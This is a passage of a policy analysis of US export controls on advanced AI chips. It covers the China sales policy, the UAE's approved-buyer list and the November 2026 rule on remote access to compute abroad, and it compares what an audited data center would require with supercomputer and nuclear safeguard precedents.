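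Nvidia reported on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from that chip. It also said it was no longer shipping the licensed products to China, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters figures in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

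The quantities matter because Chinese laboratories are still thought to train their most advanced models on Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware, although they increasingly run finished models on domestic ones. The illustrative training run described earlier would take about 290 days on 10,000 H200s and 39 days on a full allowance of 75,000. The American licenses would therefore have allowed a single buyer more than enough chips for that run. Beijing's import policy did far more than the American conditions to limit the number of chips on the mainland.

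### The UAE's list of approved buyers

In the Gulf, American conditions first applied to particular companies. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had worked with Huawei. In 2024 it agreed, as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft, to use American technology instead of Chinese, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The two companies also gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42's promise to Microsoft covered whose equipment it would use, but not what it would train on that equipment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

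In 2024, BIS offered data centers a general authorization through its "validated end user" program. Silicon reports that applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, accept reporting duties and admit American inspectors. Their governments might also have to give assurances. The program was closer to a system of audited sites than anything in the January policy for China. The November 2026 rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight.

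Since 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule, has waived the license requirement for covered chips sent to the UAE only when the recipient and all end users are on a list of buyers. Morgan Lewis calls this an entity-specific approval framework in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The list includes Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. It also includes these American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on it are G42 and its affiliate Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and to stay on the list they must become US companies by then or apply again.

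Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's record and ability to comply. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the process as new and undefined. BIS could use the process to obtain detailed undertakings from applicants, though the rule does not require any.

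An approved buyer needs no license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. The July rule sets no security standard for the buyer's data centers and gives nobody a right to inspect them. The buyer also does not have to report who its tenants are or what they train. Any such terms have to come from a separate agreement with the company or the Emirati government.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by the Emirati government's own commitment to prevent diversion and misuse of American technology. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) links chip access to another Emirati commitment, to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE could fulfil that commitment without changing how chips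 are used in Abu Dhabi.

It is not clear whether a tenant renting the chips counts as an "end user" who must be on the list. BIS used a separate term, "remote end users", in its January policy for China, which suggests that a tenant may not count. If so, G42 could rent its chips to a developer that BIS had never approved.

Approval does not override part 744 of the EAR, which restricts military and weapons uses and, since November, has controlled the rental of large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries.

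The approvals are also only loosely tied to particular buildings. BIS marked the address column for G42 and Core42 "reserved" instead of listing addresses, and a note allows approved companies to receive goods under one of BIS's license exceptions at any of their addresses in the UAE.

### The UAE under the November 2026 rule

Law firms differ on whether the November rule added a license requirement for the UAE. Holland & Knight says it did, with an exception for approved buyers. A&O Shearman and Greenberg Traurig, in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), name only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the same five in its summary. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts five additions to about 40 countries already subject to license requirements.

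The text of the July rule probably explains the difference. BIS had named the UAE in the regulation for the less powerful covered chips. For the more powerful ones, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement for most countries, but it said in the July Federal Register rule that it would keep enforcing it for unapproved buyers in the UAE.

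In November BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement. The July rule had already moved the UAE out of the country group that would otherwise have triggered a license, so the duty to get a license for the most powerful chips would have lapsed unless BIS named the UAE in the new text. Holland & Knight's account implies that it did. If so, the new provision keeps the July arrangement in place, and a firm counting only the countries with a new burden would have no reason to include the UAE.

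### Limits on who trains and on what they train

The China policy bars buyers from using the chips for military or weapons purposes, which would include training a model to design missiles. Similar restrictions in part 744 apply to approved buyers in the UAE. These restrictions do not cover training a general-purpose model, even if its developer expects it to be very good at finding security flaws or planning a chemical synthesis. Neither policy limits the size of a training run or the capability of the resulting model, and neither requires an audit of the site.

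BIS's explanation of the China policy says the receiving facility must "manage and limit" its cloud services, including model training, to prevent unauthorized access. But this again restricts who can be a customer, and a customer that passes the checks can train any model except for the barred uses. Under the July rule, an approved company in Abu Dhabi can start a training run of any size without notifying BIS.

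Export rules can deal with what happens after delivery, since the clause on model weights already attaches a promise about the product of training to the sale of a chip. BIS could add to the China policy a certification that the buyer will carry out training runs above a stated size only at an audited site. In the UAE, it could put the same term into each company's entry on the list, where it already specifies what the approval covers. But the existing certifications would be a poor model for enforcing this term, because a buyer could sign a similar one without agreeing to let an auditor in.

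## Conditions attached to rented computing power

Limits on selling chips to Chinese companies do little if those companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia. For years they could, and BIS seemed to allow it. It had advised companies that the EAR do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this advice as widely cited in cloud computing.

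The October 2023 rule on restricted-country companies covered chips supplied "for an entity" of that kind. But as National Law Review points out, BIS did not expressly say that this included chips in a third country used to rent computing power to such an entity.

### The 2025 warning and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS began with a warning in a May 2025 policy statement, which Mondaq summarizes. If a cloud company would use a supplier's advanced chips or services to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, the supplier had to treat this as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model for such a customer risked being added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses.

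The statement did not forbid renting. A supplier that investigated and found that the user was an ordinary online retailer could go ahead. BIS's guidance that month also directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. That is about 8,000 H200s at 1.25 kilowatts each, the figure implied by Tom's Hardware's estimate for Hong Kong, whereas the rule BIS eventually adopted starts at 758 chips.

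Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips through cloud services. BIS argued for the bill, and it has had some bipartisan support, but it had not become law as of mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

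### What triggers section 744.24

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. That section requires a supplier to get a license to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it has knowledge that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. The data center can be in any foreign country.

Only the computing power available to restricted-country companies counts toward the threshold. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to a Chinese company and the rest to American, French and Japanese developers without needing a license under this section. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold. The two figures measure different things, as National Law Review notes, since the old allowance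 applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to access.

As with sales, the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not where its staff log in, so a French company's laboratory in Shanghai apparently does not count as a Chinese customer.

WilmerHale points out that section 744.24 has no exemption for American cloud companies' foreign data centers. These companies are, however, exempt from the rule's separate license requirement for Singapore and the four other newly added countries. Microsoft can therefore receive chips in Singapore without that license if its supplier reports the shipments, but it still has to count its Chinese tenants.

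No license exceptions are available under section 744.24, and BIS reviews applications case by case. This review policy is more lenient than the presumption of denial that, according to A&O Shearman, still applies to sales of the more powerful chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting B200s abroad than of buying them. Case-by-case review also lets BIS ask the operator for undertakings, perhaps including inspections.

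### An example with 800 chips

Suppose a Japanese company runs a data center in Osaka and rents 500 H100s there to a Chinese-owned firm. Covered chips do not need a license merely because they are going to Japan, so the main concern is section 744.24. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the firm has access to 7,916,000 aggregate TPP, well below the threshold. The company then rents the same firm 300 more H100s at a second site in Kobe, which adds 4,749,600. If the two sites are linked, the total is 12,665,600 and the arrangement needs a license.

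| Case | Aggregate TPP that counts | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese-owned customer, linked sites | 12.67 million | Yes |
| Same customer, sites not linked | 7.92 million and 4.75 million, counted separately | No |
| Same customer, linked sites, 43 fewer chips | 11.98 million | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese-owned customers, linked sites | 12.67 million together | Unclear, probably yes |
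| Singapore firm training a model for a Chinese company, linked sites | 12.67 million | Yes, if the supplier or operator has knowledge of the arrangement |
| American developer with 50,000 H100s, training a model that it supplies to no restricted-country company | None | No |

The first two cases differ only in the connection between Osaka and Kobe. Greenberg Traurig summarizes the definition of linked data centers as those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link may be purely digital. If the operator's software sends each job to whichever site has free chips, the sites are plainly linked. It is less clear whether they are linked if they only store each other's backups. A customer could also rent 500 chips from one company and 300 from another, then coordinate them with its own software. The two operators might not know about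 each other, and their suppliers would be even less likely to find out.

Whether an operator needs a license to serve two customers depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts their chips together. In the preamble, which explains the regulation, BIS describes the restricted access as going to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. If the limit applies to each entity, the operator can provide 500 chips to one firm and 300 to another without a license. If it applies to everything the data center provides to restricted-country companies, the operator needs a license.

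Counting each customer separately fits BIS's stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models, since two unrelated firms would not normally train one together. But it would let a single group spread its rentals over several subsidiaries. National Law Review describes the threshold as measuring access provided to "covered companies" across linked facilities, which favors adding customers together. A cautious operator would do this, and might then exceed the limit by renting 80 H100s to each of ten small Chinese start-ups.

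The Singapore firm's case depends on the words "to or for". The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, extends the requirement to a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains a model for a company from a restricted country, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. The Singapore firm's 800 chips therefore count as if the Chinese company had rented them. The same would apply if the operator rented the chips to an intermediary that then rented them to Chinese firms.

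"Providing" models could cover far more than this. A Singapore developer might train a general-purpose chatbot on 800 H100s and sell access to thousands of businesses, including a retailer in Shenzhen. A literal reading of the preamble would require a license for the data center's entire service to that developer. A developer that posted its model's weights online would also, in a sense, be providing them to Chinese companies. BIS probably did not intend to control every model with a Chinese user, but the wording does not distinguish a model made to order from one that anyone can buy.

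Counting the chips can be difficult too. Many cloud customers draw on a shared pool and pay for what they use. If a Chinese-owned customer is allowed to use up to 1,000 H100s but normally runs 200, the operator could reasonably count either number. The threshold also sets no minimum duration, so 800 chips for an afternoon would seem to count the same as 800 for a year.

BIS can settle some of these doubts by informing a supplier, individually or by amending the regulations, that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up in a restricted use.

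### After the chips arrive

In the Osaka example, the operator already had all 800 chips when it signed the second contract, so there was no shipment for BIS to stop. Under the new rule, however, a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it gives the customer the additional 300 chips. Greenberg Traurig explains that this applies to any party in possession of the chips, even one that had no part in the original shipment. It is unclear whether the license would have to cover all 800 chips or only the last 300.

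According to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that using them to provide restricted-country companies with more than 12 million TPP requires a license. The supplier must also tell the recipient that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain the license. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance.

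The notice is weaker than an undertaking because the recipient promises nothing and does not agree to an inspection, but it makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance. Companies that reexport or transfer the chips must give the same notice to the next recipient, so the warning should pass from distributor to reseller to operator. An ordinary contract would need a flow-down clause to achieve this.

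To show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use, a supplier must also obtain information about the foreign data center's KYC checks on its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

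Under many contracts, a seller gains from asking few questions. Here, an operator that does not answer the supplier's questions may lose its next delivery, even if confidentiality agreements prevent it from answering. But the supplier receives the operator's account of its tenants and does not meet them, so a complete but false file could satisfy a supplier that had no other reason for doubt.

The KYC checks also seem broader than the test for whether a license is required. That test depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a start-up headquartered in Singapore might not need a license even if a Chinese investor owns 40 percent of its shares and chooses most of its directors. But the checks must look for control as well as ownership, and Holland & Knight think this may broaden the meaning of "ultimate parent". BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding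 the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day treat ownership or control from a restricted country as enough to trigger the license requirement.

### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Many operators already had large Chinese customers when the rule came out. Operators that were providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted-country companies and want to continue must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

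BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP, but an operator just below that level cannot be certain that it falls outside the term. WilmerHale find the more basic problem that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licenses would lift. The penalty is also unusual, because an operator could face restrictions on later exports, but the clause does not specify whether continuing the service without a license is itself a violation.

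The operator must hold the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied in December might still be waiting in February. The rule does not specify what the operator should do with its customers in the meantime.

BIS says some of these arrangements were already illegal under the older section 744.23. It reads that section as requiring a license, since 2023, to supply covered chips to a data center if a restricted-country company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies in violation of this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, instead describes renting as a loophole that Washington is now closing.

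The two tests can give different results. If the Osaka site has only 900 H100s, a Chinese-owned customer with 500 of them uses 56 percent. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a license under section 744.23, although 500 chips are well below the threshold in section 744.24. At a site with 20,000 chips, a Chinese-owned customer with 800 would have only 4 percent, and only section 744.24 would apply.

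### The exception for recommender systems

A data center does not need a license if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system is a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An online retailer's tool for choosing which shoes to show a customer would qualify, as would a social media company's tool for choosing the next video. BIS considers these uses less of a threat to national security.

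The exception excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if the system also makes recommendations. A retailer whose software ranks shoes and writes a sentence about each pair would seem to lose the exception. A social media company that used the chips for recommendations during the day and to train a chatbot at night would also seem to lose it.

Only this part of section 744.24 makes the license requirement depend on what a customer computes. Ownership records would not help an operator, since the same Chinese company might run both kinds of system. The operator would have to rely on the customer's promise or examine its workloads. BIS has therefore accepted in principle that a license requirement can depend on the workload, as it would have to under a rule about frontier training.

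### Whether BIS has the authority

The rule can require a license in two situations. BIS has a much firmer legal basis for requiring one to ship servers to a data center with large Chinese customers, because export controls have long depended on what a recipient will do with the goods. Requiring one when a Japanese company signs up a new tenant for machines it already owns is harder to justify.

BIS answers that its power over in-country transfers covers a change of end use, as the EAR's definition says. But the operator could reply that its end use has always been renting out computing power and that only the customer has changed. BIS might then argue that the new tenant is a new end user, but this is harder to argue because its January policy for China has a separate term for tenants.

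The Commerce Department considered controlling computing power in the mid-2000s, but its legal office concluded that it lacked the authority, according to Ryan Fedasiuk, a think tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. BIS's later support for the Remote Access Security Act suggested that it still wanted Congress to act. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

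An agency can change its interpretation of a statute, and asking Congress to confirm a power does not prove that the agency lacks it. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from much of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face. A court might therefore not consider the question until an operator contests a penalty, perhaps years after companies have changed their contracts to comply.

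The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted, though this does not make the rule unlawful.

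### Objections and support

Law firms advising the industry object mainly to the rule's uncertainty and cost. Holland & Knight expects a significant burden at every stage of the supply chain. National Law Review mocks the claim that renting to Chinese companies was always illegal, pointing out that operators had built data centers on the understanding that it was legal. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, and that they raise their concerns during the comment period. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

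Operators in Southeast Asia may feel the effects first in their financing. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. A lender will wait if the borrower cannot say when its chips will arrive. Hendrichs says some Malaysian deals were on hold even before the rule came out. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, warns that licenses for operations with Chinese clients "won't come easily".

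BIS defends the rule by arguing that companies from restricted countries could rent large amounts of computing power to train and run models that support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. For example, Fedasiuk, citing the White House, told Hindustan Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. If the White House is right, a Chinese company trained one of the strongest openly available models on chips more powerful than those it could buy under the January policy.

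Fedasiuk calls the rule long overdue but says everything will depend on enforcement. The uncertainty operators complain about may help BIS at first, because cautious companies will turn away customers the rule might allow. It will help less against an operator willing to hide who its customers are.

### The response in Southeast Asia

BIS wants foreign governments to help enforce the rule. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. Foreign companies could face temporary bans on exports or be added to the Entity List.

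A Singapore government spokesperson responded at once that the country does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that use the country to evade them.

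Wong also said the government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore use their chips. But in 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue and used only about 1 percent of the chips, because most sales recorded there are for chips delivered elsewhere. To learn how those chips are used, BIS would need similar help from the countries where they end up.

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. In CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still told operators to comply and said he did not know how the rule would affect individual companies' financing.

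Neither government has publicly promised to inspect tenants or their workloads. Their cooperation may also depend on how firmly Washington stands by it. BIS released the rule as President Trump was about to visit China, and Gilbert called it a potential "fresh bargaining chip". If Washington might trade the rule away, operators and governments have less reason to build expensive systems based on it.

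### What cloud contracts ask of customers

Cloud companies already put undertakings in their own contracts, but most are general. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement has required both sides to obey export control and sanctions laws for years. The customer must also state that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a government list of restricted parties. The Chinese-owned firm in Osaka could probably accept these terms truthfully, since most Chinese companies are not on such a list.

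Section 744.24 gives operators a reason to ask for more. The Osaka operator would want the customer to name its ultimate parent, report any change of ownership, disclose whether it trains models for restricted-country companies or supplies models to them, and promise not to sublet the chips. The operator would also need a right to suspend the service. If a Chinese company bought a Singapore customer that was renting 2,000 H100s under a three-year contract, an operator without that right might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking US export rules.

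Under these terms, an operator would know who its customer is and whom that customer works for, but not whether the customer is training a frontier model. Some standard cloud contracts restrict particular workloads. Google Cloud and Microsoft, for example, have prohibited customers from mining cryptocurrency without prior written approval. A cloud company could write a similar clause for training runs above a stated size and use it in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply.

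## What makes a site audited

The hypothetical contract clause given earlier allows large training runs only at a site with "a current audit certificate under Schedule 2", but it leaves Schedule 2 blank. Whoever fills it in has to decide what the auditor examines and who is fit to be the auditor.

People use "audited" for at least four different kinds of check. An auditor may examine a site's physical and cyber security, its stock of chips, its customers, or the models those customers train there. Passing one check is weak evidence that a site would pass the others.

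### One data center, four audits

Imagine a data center near Bergen, in Norway, with 16,000 B200 chips. Four auditors visit it in the same month.

The security auditor checks the guards, locks, staff vetting and separation between tenants' data to see whether an outsider could get in, physically or over the network. She finds nothing wrong. The inventory auditor compares the serial numbers in the racks with the purchase records, and all 16,000 chips are there and working. The customer auditor reads the operator's files on its tenants. The largest tenant is a Dutch AI company with no owners in restricted countries. It has rented 14,000 of the chips for 90 days and has truthfully described its purpose as developing a language model.

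The model auditor examines what the Dutch company trained. With 14,000 B200s for 90 days, it could have completed the illustrative run of 10^26 operations. Suppose the standard requires developers to test a model of this size for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, at fixed points during training and again before release. The company skipped the tests to save time, which changed nothing visible in the building. The site fails its model audit, although the other three auditors did their work properly.

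Conversely, a developer might test its model very carefully in a building where a night cleaner could steal the weights.

The four results also go out of date at different speeds. A chip count is accurate on the day it is taken, and a customer file is accurate until the company changes owners. A security review might hold for a year. A model can gain abilities from one month of training to the next, so test results from March may be out of date by May.

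The consent required also differs. The operator can let people into the building and, if its contracts allow, show them its customer files, but it usually has no right to show anyone a tenant's model. An undertaking that covers models therefore needs the developer's signature as well as the operator's.

Of the four, the customer audit relies most on documents. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export compliance audits, points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are statements buyers make about themselves, and that a buyer planning to divert goods will not admit it there. If the Dutch company had been a front, the auditor could have read its file carefully and still approved it unless she had checked it against outside sources.

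### The validated end user program of October 2024

BIS's Data Center Validated End User program has come closest to a legal definition of an audited site. An approved data center could receive covered chips, and most other controlled equipment it needed, without a separate license for each delivery. BIS set out the terms in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Sites could apply from any country where the chips needed a license, except countries in Country Group D:5. BIS expected only about ten applications.

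Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and describe any dealings with organizations on US restricted lists, the security at each location, and their procedures for identifying tenants. They also had to submit a plan showing how much compute each intended use would require. Export rules rarely require such a plan, but an auditor could later compare it with the compute tenants were using.

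A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, assessed each applicant. It considered the applicant's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion of the chips and misuse of computing power. The applicant's government had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe and secure. The applicant also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

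BIS would then issue an approval letter with conditions suited to the risk. Examples in the Federal Register include barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List and capping the compute available to countries of concern. The rule itself allowed the company to use the chips only at its own facility in an authorized location, and to move them within the country only to another of its authorized sites. The UAE list of July 2026 is much less strict about addresses.

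Two legal details would matter for any successor. The program treated everything in the application as a continuing representation, so a company that changed its plans had to tell BIS promptly. The American consignee statement is weaker, since it only requires the buyer to tell the exporter. But the conditions on a chip lapsed if it no longer needed a license for that location, so if BIS had relaxed its rules for the country, the owner could have kept the chip without the conditions. That makes sense for a program about risky destinations, but it would be a serious defect in one meant to confine frontier training, because the risk from the training does not fall when a country's relations with Washington improve.

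### The standards of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the program three months later. According to Mondaq, it split the authorization into a "universal" one, which covered sites in many countries, and a "national" one for a single country. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could apply for the universal authorization. A company based anywhere else, except Macau or Country Group D:5, could seek only the national one, and only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.

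In the October program, BIS asked applicants to describe their security, but in the new one it set security requirements they had to meet. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* contain nineteen paragraphs on vetting, exports, acceptable use, reporting and security. The table sorts the main requirements of both versions by the four kinds of audit.

| What the auditor examines | October 2024 | January 2025 |
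|---|---|---|
| Security | The applicant's own plans, assessed case by case | Detailed federal standards, with a yearly attestation by an accredited private assessor |
| Chips | Use only at authorized sites, with regular inventory reports | An account of chips at each facility, including losses and resales, and caps on their location |
| Customers | Lists of customers, with limits on access by restricted parties | Continuing checks on end users, usage logs and bans on transfers to restricted parties |
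| Models | A description of how customers use the compute | Limits on where, and for whom, the company may train certain models, and on where it may store their weights |

The security standard was essentially FedRAMP High, which cloud companies must meet to handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. The accredited assessor had to have already certified a cloud provider at that level. Server halls could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet its staff and plan against seizure of the chips.

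BIS also required the company to set and monitor a maximum output rate for every interface through which someone could reach an advanced model's weights. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface built to resist such theft. For the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, the six-month threshold works out at about 63 kilobytes a second. That is slower than an ordinary home connection, so the stricter requirement would have applied very widely.

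Other paragraphs limited where companies could place their chips, which served to keep large clusters in friendly countries. A universal validated end user based in a partner country could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Paragraph 7 came closest to the proposal to confine frontier training. Without BIS's permission, an approved company could not train certain advanced models "in whole or in part" outside the United States and its partners. It also could not rent out compute for such training to customers based outside those countries. Because the rule covered partial training, splitting a run between an approved country and an unapproved one would also have broken it.

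The paragraph had gaps. It permitted fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that used up to 25 percent as many operations as the original run. For the illustrative model, that would be equivalent to running 3,500 B200s for 90 days, a large project in itself. It also covered only models whose developers keep the weights private, and a closing note to the guidelines exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code. A developer that meant to publish its weights could therefore have trained a model of the same size outside the partner countries.

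Paragraph 7 also covered the approved company's parents and subsidiaries. An American cloud company that wanted chips for a site in India would therefore have accepted limits on its conduct everywhere, including at sites where no shipment needed a license. The security paragraphs refer to "the VEU's datacenters", which read literally would include those in the United States, though BIS may have meant only the sites that received chips under the authorization. The government can still ask a company for promises about its domestic sites in return for permission to ship abroad. This is a sound way to partly make up for US export rules not covering purely domestic sales, but a company that never ships abroad would have no reason to agree.

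None of this would have caught the Dutch company in Bergen. Norway and the Netherlands were both partner countries, so paragraph 7 allowed the run. The building was secure, the chips were present and the tenant was respectable. The 2025 standards did not require anyone to test the model for dangerous abilities during or after training. They required thorough audits of security and inventory and a reasonable audit of customers, but they restricted where models could be trained instead of requiring audits of the models.

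### How the program ended

Companies never had to meet these standards. The Commerce Department abandoned enforcement of the rule two days before the first deadline, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Even with enforcement, the requirements for baseline security, AI-specific security and staff vetting in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would not have applied until 15 January 2026.

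The guidelines nevertheless remained in the Code of Federal Regulations as of late August 2026. Holland & Knight reported that the November 2026 rule then removed the data center program. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it says "has never been enforced".

The fullest legal description of an audited site is therefore mostly untested. Cloud companies already meet its security standard for government work, but there is no experience to show what complying with the other requirements would have cost, or whether assessors could have caught an operator determined to cheat.

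### Safeguard plans for supercomputers

American officials had tried more intrusive controls on supercomputers in the 1980s. Foreign weather services and universities wanted machines that could also help design nuclear weapons, so even a buyer's honest description of its purpose gave little assurance about later use. In the late 1980s the United States sold India a Cray X-MP/14 for weather forecasting, after declining to supply a more powerful model. The United States and Japan, whose companies made nearly all such machines, coordinated the conditions of sale.

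In the 1990s, the Commerce Department listed these conditions in Supplement No. 3 to part 742 of the EAR, and licensing officers could choose from them case by case. The buyer would station security staff at the computer, and the exporter would keep its own representatives there or readily available to advise. The security staff would decide who could use the computer, issue accounts and passwords, inspect the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year. If necessary, they could examine a program before it ran, stop a run in progress and read its output. The buyer would also agree to inspections after delivery.

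This went well beyond the 2025 standards because someone on site had the authority to look at the work itself. It shows that a government can attach such a condition to the sale of a computer and that buyers will accept it if they want the machine badly enough.

The comparison holds less well for a modern data center. A Cray was one machine in one room, and a security officer could get to know its users. A large cloud site may have thousands of tenants, many of whom chose the provider because it promises not to look at their data. The programs are also harder to judge. A physicist could probably recognize a weapons calculation from the code or the results, but the code for training a dangerous model may be almost identical to the code for training a harmless one. The size of a job is easier to check. One that occupies 14,000 chips for three months should stand out in any log that has not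 been falsified, so the daily inspection of logs transfers to AI better than the reading of programs does.

Safeguard plans also depended on the computer remaining much more powerful than ordinary machines. During the 1990s the government repeatedly raised the performance level at which its strictest controls applied, as ordinary processors improved and buyers learned to link them together. A rule for frontier training would face similar pressure to raise its threshold. The plans also relied on security staff employed by the buyer. The exporter's representatives provided some outside check, but the exporter hoped to sell the buyer its next computer.

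### Inspected reactors after CIRUS

Nuclear suppliers learned from harder experience that promises are unreliable without inspection. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States sold the heavy water it needed. India promised both governments to use the reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai. International inspectors had no access to it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now does such inspections, did not yet exist when the parties signed.

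On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its word.

The promise's central term was open to interpretation, and no outsider could check what happened to the plutonium. The suppliers set out to fix both problems. From 1975 they met in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 the IAEA published their guidelines as INFCIRC/254. Under the guidelines, a member supplies listed nuclear items only if the recipient's government formally rules out using them for any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, and accepts IAEA safeguards on them. In 1992 the group began requiring states without recognized nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including what they had made themselves, as a condition of new supply. It exempted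 India from this condition in 2008.

This is the most encouraging precedent for confining frontier training. A small number of suppliers agreed not to deliver to a facility unless inspectors could enter it, and the practice has lasted almost fifty years. However, these suppliers were governments acting together, and they agreed only after an explosion. A single government or company that demanded inspections might lose the sale to a competitor that did not.

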